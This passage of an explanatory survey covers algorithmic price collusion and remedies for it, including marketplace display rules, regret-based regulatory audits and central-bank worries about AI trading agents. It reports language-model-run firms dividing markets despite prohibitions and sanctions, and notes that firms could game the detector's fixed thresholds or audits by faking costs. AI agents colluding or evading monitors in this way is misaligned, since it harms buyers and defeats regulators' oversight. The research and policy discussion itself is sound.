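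Johnson and colleagues tested the rule on Q-learning sellers much like those of Calvano and colleagues. Without the rule, the average price was 1.68. Showing every buyer only one seller lowered the price by 7%, but buyers' surplus also fell by about 7%. In a second market, where the products were much closer substitutes, the price fell by 8% and buyers' surplus rose by 35%, since buyers lose little when they can see only one of two nearly identical products.

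They then varied the sellers' step size and rate of experimentation over 10,000 combinations, applying the rule to 70% of buyers. The rule helped buyers in 83% of combinations when the products were close substitutes, but in only 13% when they were more distinct. A marketplace would therefore have to know how closely its products substitute for one another before using this rule.

### Making a price cut pay in later rounds

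A second rule, *dynamic price-directed prominence*, also depends on past prices. The seller with the lowest price in the first round becomes the only one shown. It keeps this position until it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a fixed margin. The position then goes to whichever seller is cheapest.

A cartel holds together because its members punish any seller that cuts its price, and the margin protects the price-cutter from that punishment. Suppose two colluding sellers in the example agree to charge 1.80 and share the sales, earning 0.28 a round each on average. One of them charges slightly less in the first round, earns about 0.55 and wins the position. If the margin is 1.35, it can then lower its price to 1.35 and earn 0.33 a round from then on, because a rival would need a negative price to displace it. Cheating pays more than colluding in every round, however patient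 the sellers are. Both sellers therefore want to be the one that cheats, so they compete for the position from the start and the price falls to cost.

In simulations, prices fell much further under this rule than under the simpler one, and buyers' surplus sometimes rose by more than 75%. *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023), the published version of the same work, explains that the rule stops the programs from taking turns making sales and splitting the profits.

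The protection can also keep out better sellers. With a margin of 1.35 and a price of 1, a newcomer could not win the position even if its production cost were zero. In their *Supplement to "Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms"*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) propose that the marketplace cancel the protection in randomly chosen rounds and let all sellers compete equally. They prove that the price still falls to cost if the margin is large enough and cancellations are rare enough.

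The supplement also extends the rule to several displayed sellers, which would restore some choice. But with the example's demand settings, a marketplace that displays two sellers would need nearly 6,000 sellers in the market to meet the condition that guarantees prices at cost. The rule might still work with fewer, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

### Training the marketplace's display rule

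Brero and colleagues looked for a rule that would keep prices low without hiding sellers. A threshold rule shows buyers every seller whose price is at or below a limit. If the limit is just above cost, all sellers do best to charge no more than the limit, so buyers get low prices and can choose among all the sellers. The marketplace would have to know the sellers' costs to set this limit, so Brero and colleagues instead trained the marketplace by reinforcement learning.

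The marketplace keeps a rule fixed for 50,000 rounds while Q-learning sellers adapt to it. The sellers then stop learning for 30 rounds, and the marketplace's reward is the buyers' surplus in those rounds. It then adjusts its rule and starts again. Slowly changing congestion tolls also rely on agents adapting faster than the rules change. When Brero and colleagues instead rewarded the marketplace in every round, the rewards reflected the behaviour of sellers that had not yet adapted to the rule, and the results were no better than under dynamic prominence.

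With the two-stage method, buyers' surplus came close to its maximum of about 0.94. The sellers could choose among only five prices, and at the end of training the page showed both sellers charging the lowest profitable one, about 1.24. By the same formula, surplus would be 0.52 at 1.68, the price sellers reached without any rule in the earlier simulations, and 0.77 at 1.24 if buyers saw only one seller.

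The marketplace learned equally well without access to the sellers' internal estimates. But training took 50 million rounds, which would take 95 years in a live market where sellers reprice every minute. A real marketplace would therefore have to train its rule in simulation and rely on its actual sellers behaving like the simulated ones.

Brero and colleagues tested one such mismatch by raising the sellers' costs after training. Under a single fixed limit, buyers' surplus fell to zero because the sellers could no longer cover their costs at any price the marketplace would show. A more flexible rule, whose limit depends on current prices, worked much better if sellers sometimes quoted random prices during training. It allowed higher prices when costs were higher and still reduced collusion considerably when they weren't. But sellers with low costs might exploit this flexibility by learning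 to price as if their costs had risen.

Learned interventions can also do harm. Brero and colleagues cite earlier work by Abada and Lambin, who trained a program to regulate simulated electricity markets and found that welfare was lower than under collusion.

### Penalties for language-model firms

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested sanctions on firms run by language models. Two firms make the same two products. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. In every round they choose how much of each to produce, knowing past prices, quantities and profits. They can't talk to each other. Lin and others had already shown that language models in this setting tend to divide the market, with each firm concentrating on one product.

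The firms used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in all six possible pairings. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 markets under each of three conditions:

- *No governance:* the prompt only asks each firm to maximise its long-run profit.
- *A written prohibition:* the prompt also forbids collusion, market division and restricting output, and warns that someone may be monitoring the firms.
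- *Enforced sanctions:* a program monitors the market and applies a published schedule of penalties. A firm first gets a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit (at least $200), and finally a temporary suspension. Each round, every firm sees its own status, its rival's status and how to return to good standing.

Each run received a grade from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe collusion), based on how unevenly each firm splits its output between the products and how concentrated each product's sales are in one firm. Both measures are relative to the equilibrium of a single round.

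With the demand and costs that Lin and others used, a firm in that equilibrium devotes 64% of its output to the product it makes more cheaply. If this share exceeds 67% for either firm, the run is in at least tier 2. The cut-offs for tiers 3 and 4 are 74% and 84%. High concentration can also put a run in a higher tier.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
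| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Sanctions lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. The prohibition had no reliable effect. It lowered the mean tier for two copies of Grok from 3.20 to 2.40, but raised it for two copies of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

The firms sometimes broke the rules even though they knew about the penalties. The monitoring program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

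### What the detector can miss

The tiers measure market division, which does not always lead to high prices. Under Lin's demand and costs, the equilibrium price of each product is about $63, and perfect market division by profit-maximising firms would raise it to $70. But Lin's models often overproduced, with splits of roughly 80 units to 5. If both firms follow that pattern, 85 units of each product reach the market and the price is $57.50, which is below the equilibrium price even though the run is in tier 4.

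Profits also suggest that the ungoverned firms were far from a perfect cartel. Together they earned an average of $79,829 per run. Runs lasted at least 25 rounds, so they averaged at most about $3,190 a round, compared with $2,889 in equilibrium and $3,600 under perfect market division. The sanctions clearly changed how firms divided production, but how much buyers gained is uncertain.

The reverse error is also possible. Suppose each firm makes 36 units of its cheaper product and 24 of the other. Total supply of each product is then 60 and the price is $70, the same as under perfect market division. Each firm earns $1,560 instead of the equilibrium profit of $1,444. But outputs are more evenly spread than in equilibrium, so the run would be in tier 0.

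The monitoring program uses the same two measures that define the tiers, and it sends firms notices advising them to diversify. Firms could therefore improve their tier by avoiding what the program detects, without competing harder. The program also checks for firms that change output together and firms whose outputs stay very similar, which might catch some of these schemes. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms may learn to game fixed thresholds.

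Sanctions also have to be likely enough to deter. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the condition as

p × S ≥ gain from collusion,

where p is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction and S is the expected loss from it. Perfect market division gains each firm $356 a round and brings its profit to $1,800. A 35% fine costs $630, so it deters a firm only if the chance of paying it is at least 57%. For a 100% fine, 20% is enough. In the experiment the detector saw every quantity, and its designers could calculate the competitive outcome exactly. A real marketplace sees prices and sales but seldom costs, so it might fine a firm that specialises simply because it is good at making one product. Some proposed audits avoid judging market shares by testing each seller's regret.

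### What the marketplace earns

A marketplace may not want to lower prices even if it could. The table shows total sales and revenue in the two-seller example, assuming the cost of 1 includes any fees.

| Outcome | Price | Units sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers shown, collusive price | 1.78 | 0.83 | 1.47 |
| Both sellers shown, competitive price | 1.47 | 0.94 | 1.39 |
| One seller shown, price at cost | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

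If the marketplace charges a fixed fee per unit, moving from the first outcome to the last raises its income by about 19%. If it takes a percentage of revenue, the same move cuts its income by a third. Revenue in this example is highest at a price of about 1.73, close to where the learning sellers settled on their own, so a marketplace paid by commission would have almost no financial reason to intervene.

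This conflict does not always arise. The supplement by Johnson and colleagues shows that a marketplace paid by commission gains from lower prices if sellers' costs are high enough, because prices would otherwise exceed the level that maximises revenue. The marketplace may also value buyers' surplus directly, for example to keep them coming back. But if it can change its commission after introducing a prominence rule, buyers do not always gain. In a competitive market where the rule hides only one seller, they are certain to gain if the marketplace gives their surplus at least as much weight as its commissions.

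The display can also make collusion easier. Random tie-breaking divides sales evenly among sellers that charge the same price, so a cartel doesn't have to arrange the division itself. A marketplace that sells advertising slots also has a reason to tolerate high margins, since sellers that earn more per sale can bid more per click in its auctions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Affonso on how buyers may lose when language models do the shopping, even without any agreement to collude, because a marketplace and its sellers can each learn to exploit the models' biases in ways that reinforce each other. A regulator that relies on marketplaces to keep prices competitive would therefore need to examine their fees and recommendation systems as well as the sellers' software.

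## Regulatory audits of pricing algorithms

A regulator can't count on marketplaces to keep sellers' algorithms competitive, and reading an algorithm's code may not reveal whether it will learn to collude. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed testing results instead. Sellers could use any pricing algorithm but would have to keep records that show low regret. This is close to legally requiring a learning rule, but it sets a standard for the outcome and leaves the method to the seller.

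Regret can expose collusion because its calculation holds rivals' prices fixed and so leaves out retaliation. The Q-learning sellers of Calvano and colleagues kept prices high by retaliating, so they would show high regret.

### Two kinds of regret

Ordinary regret here means external (best-in-hindsight) regret, the comparison with the best single price. Calibrated regret, also called swap regret, allows a separate replacement for each price the seller used. If σ(p) is the replacement for price p, calibrated regret is the largest value, over all choices of σ, of the average over rounds of

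profit at σ(p) − profit at p,

with rivals' prices and demand unchanged. It is never lower than ordinary regret, because σ could replace every price with the same one. With a fixed set of prices, it vanishes exactly when internal regret does.

An example from Hartline and colleagues shows why the difference matters. Two sellers offer different products, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Buyers choose the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or buy nothing if neither is worth its price. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.1, and seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise the quarter of buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. The table shows seller 1's expected profit per arriving buyer.

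| Seller 1's price | From low-value buyers | From other buyers | From all buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.020 | 0.108 | 0.128 |
| 0.52 | 0 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| 0.66 | 0 | 0.158 | 0.158 |

Suppose seller 1 charges low-value buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. It earns 0.020 from the first group and 0.158 from the second. The total of 0.178 is slightly more than any single price would earn, so the seller has no ordinary regret. But charging the second group 0.52 instead of 0.66 would have earned 0.177 from them, so its calibrated regret is 0.177 − 0.158 = 0.019. Without the private information, competitive prices in this market are about 0.50 for seller 1 and 0.55 for seller 2.

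The regulator doesn't have to find out what the seller knew, because useful information shows up as differences in the seller's own prices. Sellers can also use information without violating the standard. For example, hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays, as long as each price is a good response to that day's demand.

Ordinary regret also has a weakness when nobody has private information. Jason Hartline's survey *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a learner with three actions. For 500 rounds, its opponent behaves so that the first action earns a tiny positive amount per round, the second −1 and the third 0. For the next 500, they earn −1, 1 and 0 respectively. A learner that compares past totals, as multiplicative weights does, starts with the first action and switches to the third soon after the change, when the first action's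 total falls below zero. The second action is now the best, but its total starts near −500 and takes the rest of the game to recover. The opponent can exploit the learner during all those rounds. A learner with low calibrated regret compares the third action with the others only over the rounds in which it played the third, so it soon finds that the second is better.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) constructs a pricing market in which one seller manipulates a rival that chooses prices by comparing their past total profits. Both sellers charge more than the competitive price for a fixed share of the rounds and earn more than in any correlated equilibrium. They would still pass a test of ordinary regret, because their ordinary regret vanishes over time.

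### The audit, step by step

The original audit has five steps.

1. In every round, the seller records the probability its algorithm gave each price, the price it drew, and the quantity it sold. It doesn't have to record rivals' prices or reveal its code.
2. The regulator estimates what other prices would have sold. For each round, it divides the quantity sold by the probability of the price charged, and enters zero for every other price. If a price has a 20% probability and would sell to 30% of buyers, its entry averages 1.5 in a fifth of rounds and is zero in the rest. The overall average is 0.3, which is correct.
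3. For each price the seller used, the regulator finds the replacement with the largest estimated gain, then adds up these gains.
4. The regulator rarely knows the seller's cost, so it repeats the calculation for every cost in a plausible range and keeps the lowest regret.
5. It adds a margin for statistical error. The seller passes if the result is at most 2r, where r is the target regret.

With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r will pass with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A seller whose regret exceeds 2r at every plausible cost will fail with the same probability.

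"Enough" can be an enormous amount. Suppose the seller has k possible prices, the highest is P, and the algorithm gives each price a probability of at least m in every round. For a confidence level of 1 − α, the proof needs

T ≥ 8 · ln(2k²/α) · (kP/r)² · (1/m + 1)²

rounds. (The theorem in the main text has a 2 in place of the 8, but the proof in the appendix needs the larger number.) With ten prices up to 1, a minimum probability of 1%, a target regret of 0.01 and 95% confidence, that is about 680 billion rounds. At one round a second, it would take over 21,000 years.

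Theoretical bounds are often pessimistic, but the pass rule includes the error margin. In this example, even a seller with an estimated regret of zero couldn't pass before about 42 billion rounds.

Trying every price also costs the seller money. Hartline and colleagues show that a seller can make any good algorithm auditable by adding random prices. If each of ten prices must be used at least 1% of the time, a tenth of the algorithm's prices would be random, which could add up to 0.1 to its regret, ten times the target. Lowering the minimum to 0.1% would cut the added regret to at most 0.01 but multiply the data requirement by almost 100. The current pass rule is too demanding for most sellers. Hartline and colleagues consider the audit best suited to online markets with very frequent sales and leave a better bound as an open problem.

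### Prices the seller never tries

The refined audit of 2025 no longer requires sellers to try every price. It assumes that raising a price never increases sales. If a seller never charged 0.70 but sold to 40% of buyers at 0.60, the audit assumes that it would also have sold to 40% at 0.70. If the seller tried no lower price either, the audit assumes that everyone would have bought. These are the most damaging assumptions consistent with the data, so Hartline and colleagues call the result pessimistic regret.

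A seller can now skip a price for harmless reasons, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00, but it can't safely avoid all high prices. If a seller with a cost of 0.10 sells to 40% of buyers at 0.60, it earns 0.20 per potential buyer. It would earn 0.24 at 0.70 if the same share still bought, so it appears to have charged too little. To show that buyers would have left, it has to try some higher prices.

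The refined version also helps sellers that can't supply exact probabilities. If an algorithm changes its prices gradually, the regulator can estimate the probabilities from the prices the algorithm charged over a period. Hartline and colleagues proved that no test can be more lenient than theirs and still reliably fail sellers whose regret doesn't vanish.

Both versions of the audit evaluate a seller's sales record rather than its algorithm. If a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, it passes when the competitive one runs. Hartline and colleagues proved that no one can determine from sales data what the other program would have done.

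### When low regret leads to competitive prices

If every seller's calibrated regret vanishes, the distribution of their prices over time converges to the set of correlated equilibria, just as it does when internal regret vanishes. When the cheapest seller wins every sale, the only correlated equilibrium is the competitive one, so the sellers' average behaviour becomes competitive.

Some simpler algorithms do better than their regret guarantees suggest. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, by Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, studies mean-based algorithms, which rarely choose a price whose average past profit is clearly lower than another's. They include multiplicative weights and a version of Exp3, a related rule for sellers that see only their own profit. If all sellers use such algorithms, they eventually stop using any price that can't be a best reply to prices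 their rivals might still reasonably charge. If the sellers are also identical, and either the cheapest wins every sale or demand is linear, only the competitive price or two neighbouring prices remain.

The paper also tested four common algorithms that the theorem doesn't cover: Thompson sampling, an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, an epsilon-greedy rule, and Exp3 with a fixed rate of experimentation. Two sellers chose among 21 prices for 250,000 rounds in five different markets. Prices stayed high only when both sellers used the UCB rule, which picks the price with the most optimistic profit estimate. Two copies of this rule can test the same prices at the same time, so neither discovers how much it would gain by undercutting the other. Even then, results varied widely between runs, and the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. Almost all pairs of different algorithms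 reached competitive prices.

The paper concludes that people often overstate the risk of algorithmic collusion. This conclusion is reasonable for these algorithms, but they don't base their prices on what rivals charged in the last round, so they can't learn to retaliate as the Q-learning sellers did. The theorem also assumes that every seller uses a mean-based algorithm, but in the manipulation example a mean-based seller faces a rival that behaves differently.

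### A rival that optimises against the learner

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) showed that one no-regret seller isn't enough to keep prices low, even if its calibrated regret also vanishes. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and buyers always take the lower price as long as it is at most 1. Competition would drive the price close to zero, but seller 2 instead draws its price at random each round from a fixed distribution. Its price is above p with probability 0.37/p, for any p from 0.37 up to just under 1, and is exactly 1 in 37% of rounds.

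| Seller 1's price | Chance of a sale | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 74% | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 46% | 0.37 |
| just under 1 | 37% | 0.37 |

Seller 2 can adjust the distribution slightly to make the highest of these prices the most profitable for seller 1. Any no-regret algorithm then learns to charge just under 1. Seller 2 makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and it also earns 0.37 a round on average. Buyers pay about 0.74, compared with 1 under a monopoly. (The exact value of 0.37 is 1/e.)

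Seller 2 never reacts to seller 1, so it makes no threats. It also doesn't need to find this exact distribution. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices stay well above the competitive level as long as seller 2 earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, though the guaranteed level is lower.

This example shows that one seller meeting the standard isn't enough to make a market competitive, and neither is a rule that only bans threats. An audit of both sellers would still detect the problem. Seller 1 passes, but seller 2 has a regret of about 0.63, because it could have undercut seller 1 in every round and earned almost 1 instead of 0.37.

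Seller 2 would have a strong reason to avoid the audit, because complying would cost it nearly all its profit. Other owners also had reasons to drop a prescribed learning rule, but here seller 1 also gains when seller 2 avoids the audit, so it has no reason to complain. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that if seller 1's algorithm has vanishing calibrated regret, there is a fixed price distribution for seller 2 that puts the two algorithms in equilibrium, meaning neither seller gains by switching algorithms.

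They suggest widening the definition of collusion to cover such cases. In *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, Hartline (2026) disagrees. He argues that collusion requires at least two parties to behave uncompetitively, and seller 1 is only responding to its market. The disagreement is partly about words, since Hartline also wants regulation to stop seller 2. He concedes that this could be difficult, because a manipulator may look just like a naive seller that never optimises its prices. The audit would fail both, so a shop that sets a high price out of habit might break the law without having coordinated with anyone.

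### Passing as a seller with higher costs

When a seller's costs are uncertain, the audit assumes costs that favor the seller, so it can let high prices through. Hartline and colleagues simulated two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and no memory of past prices. They used the market from the first table, but without the private information. In most of the 100 runs of a million rounds each, the sellers settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65 instead of the competitive 0.50 and 0.55.

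The audit's regret estimate for seller 1 was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1 and about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost but pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible. The simulation compared these estimates with the threshold without adding the error margin that the full pass rule requires. After a million rounds, that margin would have been well over 100, so no seller could have passed.

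Under the demand formula, if seller 2 charges 0.65, seller 1's most profitable price is about 0.47 plus half its cost. That price is 0.52 if its cost is 0.1, and 0.60 if its cost is about 0.26. A regulator that can't rule out a cost of 0.26 therefore can't tell this outcome from competition, however much data it has.

Both algorithms used the true costs and reached these prices through errors in learning. A seller could also reach them deliberately by giving its software a false cost. Hartline and colleagues accept this as an old problem of competition law, because a human manager can also price as if costs were higher. A regulator could examine the firm's accounts to narrow the range of plausible costs, or require software vendors to log the cost that each client enters. Either step would make the audit less automatic and more expensive.

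### When only some sellers comply

An audit that covers only part of a market may still help if there are many sellers. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies N sellers whose AI agents keep prices high in an equilibrium of the repeated game. The lowest price wins every sale, and the monopoly price is 1. One seller then starts setting prices by hand, modeled as a switch to a no-regret strategy. If that seller previously earned no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most (1 + ln N)/N. This bound is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred.

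If a seller earned no more than an equal share of the monopoly profit, 1/N, switching to a no-regret algorithm can't raise its profit above 1/N, because the agents were in equilibrium. Since the new algorithm has no regret, no fixed price p would have earned more than 1/N either. The chance that all rivals charge more than p is therefore at most 1/(Np). Adding up these chances over all prices from 0 to 1 shows that the lowest rival price averages at most (1 + ln N)/N.

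If M sellers switch, the average price is at most M/e^(M−1), whatever the others do. This limit is 0.74 for two sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. In this model, five audited sellers could protect buyers even if every other seller tried to keep prices high.

The departure of only one seller gives much weaker protection. If the remaining agents can tell who has left and adapt, prices can stay high however many sellers there are. The model also assumes identical products, and its bounds don't apply where products differ, because a cheap seller then wins only some of its rivals' customers. People may not price like no-regret learners either, although Collina and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which prices rose as more sellers adopted AI agents.

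### What the law covers

Under the Sherman Act, American courts now generally require evidence that firms agreed on prices, and the Supreme Court said in 1993 that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful. Sellers whose separate algorithms learn to keep prices high have usually made no agreement. Courts are cautious partly because it is hard to design a remedy. Judge Stephen Breyer asked in 1988 how anyone could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. A regret test comes close to such an order, because it checks only whether each price was a good response to the prices rivals actually charged.

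Pricing software that competitors share is easier to challenge. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that landlords used it to share confidential information and align their rents. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting the same year. California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025, and the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a Senate bill introduced that January, would add federal rules.

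Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, criticise these measures as bans on algorithms or on communication between them. California's law is narrower, since it targets algorithms that competitors use in common. But their argument does count against any rule that requires algorithms to be completely independent. If the first action in the earlier three-action game earns ½ per round in the first half, no single action earns more than zero over the whole game, but a player without calibrated regret earns at least ¼ per round, because it has to change actions when conditions change. Its switches therefore carry valuable information. Hartline and colleagues proved that this also happens in some games between two learning algorithms, though they acknowledge that their games are worst cases.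 A law against all such information would forbid the learning that a regret audit requires.

Regulators could restrict particular data that pricing algorithms use, such as rivals' past prices, instead of banning all indirect communication. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) supports this narrower rule, finding that when sellers change prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on the information the algorithms use to set prices.

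European Union law similarly prohibits agreements and concerted practices, under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, but lets a firm adapt independently to what its rivals do. Firms can infringe Article 101 through shared software. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system capped discounts and sent the travel agencies using it a message about the cap. The Court of Justice held that courts could presume that agencies aware of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they distanced themselves from it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors add that firms are responsible for their pricing algorithms, as they are for their employees. This rule assigns liability for infringements but doesn't prohibit independent learning.

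Britain's Competition Act 1998 contains a similar prohibition. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority found that two sellers of posters on Amazon had agreed not to undercut each other and had used repricing software to carry out the agreement. Despite the software, the case still depended on an agreement between people. After a market investigation, the authority can also impose remedies where features of a market harm competition, without proving that any firm broke the law. This power might let it act against sellers whose algorithms learn separately.

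None of the American measures that Hartline and colleagues listed in July 2026 uses a regret test, and they still described statistical audits as a proposal. Their list doesn't cover Europe or Britain, so it doesn't show whether an authority there has adopted such a test. They suggest a safe harbour that would legally protect algorithms that pass an audit. This would be easier to introduce than a compulsory audit, but a seller that profits by manipulating a no-regret rival could decline to take part.

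## Financial supervisors and AI trading agents

Competition authorities could use regret tests to catch sellers whose software keeps prices too high. Financial supervisors also worry about collusion between trading programs, but they worry more about sudden price collapses. In 2026, members of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which monitors such risks to the whole financial system, discussed how to prepare for markets in which AI agents trade with one another.

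### What supervisors fear

One fear is that many agents will react to the same event in the same way. In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in *Agents of change* (2026) that such agents could amplify volatility in stressed markets, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that traders might rely on a few models trained on overlapping data, so a shared flaw or manipulated input could disrupt markets more broadly, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

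Agents that respond alike can deepen a fall in price, and the effect grows with their share of the market. Suppose some agents all sell after a fall in price. If they made up the whole market, a 1% fall in one minute would lead to selling that lowered the price another 1.2% in the next. If they make up a share s of the market, each minute's fall is 1.2s times the previous minute's. The table shows the falls that follow when bad news lowers the price by 1%, with percentages added rather than compounded for simplicity.

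| Share of similar agents | Size of each fall relative to the last | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| 75% | 0.9 | 10% |
| 90% | 1.08 | keeps growing |

None of these agents is faulty. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the FPC likewise thought harm could arise even if each system pursued its intended objective.

The best current evidence of similar trading is about hedge funds, not AI agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes hedge funds that borrow heavily to pursue similar strategies in many government bond markets. Market contacts suggested that these funds had helped push up French bond yields by cutting their positions, though the effects on other markets were limited.

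The second fear is collusion. In May 2024, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, gave a speech about "deep trading agents", which human traders might not fully understand. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports his warning that such agents could collude in ways that evade detection. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that he raised collusion again in November 2026, along with volatility and threats to liquidity.

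Simulations support this concern. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji trained Q-learning programs to trade on private information about an asset's value. A program that trades heavily moves the price and reveals its information. The programs learned to trade more cautiously than they would have under competition, which raised their profits and made prices less informative. Some did so by punishing rivals that traded heavily, much like the simulated sellers in the study by Calvano and colleagues. Others had wrongly learned that heavy trading was unprofitable.

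The third fear is that liquidity, the ability to trade quickly without moving the price much, will disappear. Liquidity depends on market makers, firms that continually offer to buy and sell, and most of them can stop whenever they like. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. US regulators found that buy orders in the main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level. Many of the firms that pulled back used conventional trading programs, so the danger predates AI agents. Agents that share a model might worsen it by all withdrawing at once.

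Supervisors also worry about agents withdrawing money from banks. Barr said that agents that detected trouble at a bank might move their owners' deposits elsewhere without waiting for instructions, so the bank and its regulators would have to react faster.

So far, few firms appear to let AI agents trade on their own. Breeden said trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and Barr said generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. Business Quarter describes an October survey of British financial firms in which 46% of respondents to the full survey had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all uses of agents, including many unrelated to trading.

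### How a circuit breaker works

Breeden said the Bank was exploring whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A circuit breaker pauses trading after a large price move, while a kill switch usually stops one program or firm from trading.

American stock exchanges, including the New York Stock Exchange, use a circuit breaker that compares the S&P 500 with its previous closing level.

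| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | trading stops for the rest of the day |

The first two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day.

A pause in trading gives people time to check the news, find money to buy with and switch off faulty programs. Even a short pause may help. During the 2010 crash, the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in the S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the contract's price began to recover, although many individual shares kept falling and some briefly traded for a cent.

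But a pause does not change how agents react to falling prices, so each fall still leads to a larger one. In the example with 90% similar agents, the market passes the 7% threshold in the sixth minute. If the agents keep selling after the halt, the market passes 13% after only four more minutes of trading and 20% three minutes later. If the halt instead makes them forget the earlier fall, the selling stops, but the next piece of bad news restarts it.

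A circuit breaker therefore offers at most the weakest kind of convergence, in which prices stay within a known range. Even that lasts only one day, because each closing level sets new thresholds. Prices can also jump past a threshold. On 16 March 2020, during the Covid-19 panic, the S&P 500 was down more than 7% within seconds of the opening. After the halt it fell further and closed 12% down, just short of the second threshold.

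### Selling before the halt

A circuit breaker can also give traders a reason to sell. Someone who needs to sell today may rush to do so if a halt looks likely, and that selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing showed in a theoretical model that it can arise even among rational traders. In their model, a circuit breaker lowers prices and makes them more volatile as they near the threshold.

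The best-known case comes from China, which introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The market fell past both thresholds on the rule's first day. It did so again three days later, closing within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule. The thresholds were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. But investors were also worried about China's falling currency, so the circuit breaker may not have caused all of the rush.

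Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In a 2003 study, David Cho, Jeffrey Russell, George Tiao and Ruey Tsay examined Taiwan's daily limits on the price of each share. They found that prices sped up as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of the same effect near the lower limit, the one that matters for panic selling. In the United States, the index reached the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020. An industry working group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. On three of those days, however, the index reached the threshold within six minutes of the opening, so there was little time to observe a rush.

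Researchers have to distinguish the magnet effect from ordinary momentum, since a market that is down 6% is likely to reach 7% with or without a halt at that level. AI agents add uncertainty because an agent that learns from experience could learn that selling just before a threshold is profitable.

### Auctions that don't reward speed

In 2015, Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed changing the game itself. Most exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a market maker offers to sell a share at $100.01, and public news then raises its value to $100.10. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while ten fast traders try to accept it. If all eleven are equally fast, the market maker has a one-in-eleven chance of cancelling in time, and otherwise loses nine cents. Market makers protect themselves by offering everyone worse prices, and firms spend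 heavily on faster connections.

In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and treats them as simultaneous. It then carries out all the trades at the price where supply meets demand. The market maker now usually has time to cancel. If it doesn't, the ten fast traders have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $100.10. Being a ten-thousandth of a second faster helps only if the news arrives in the last thousandth of the interval.

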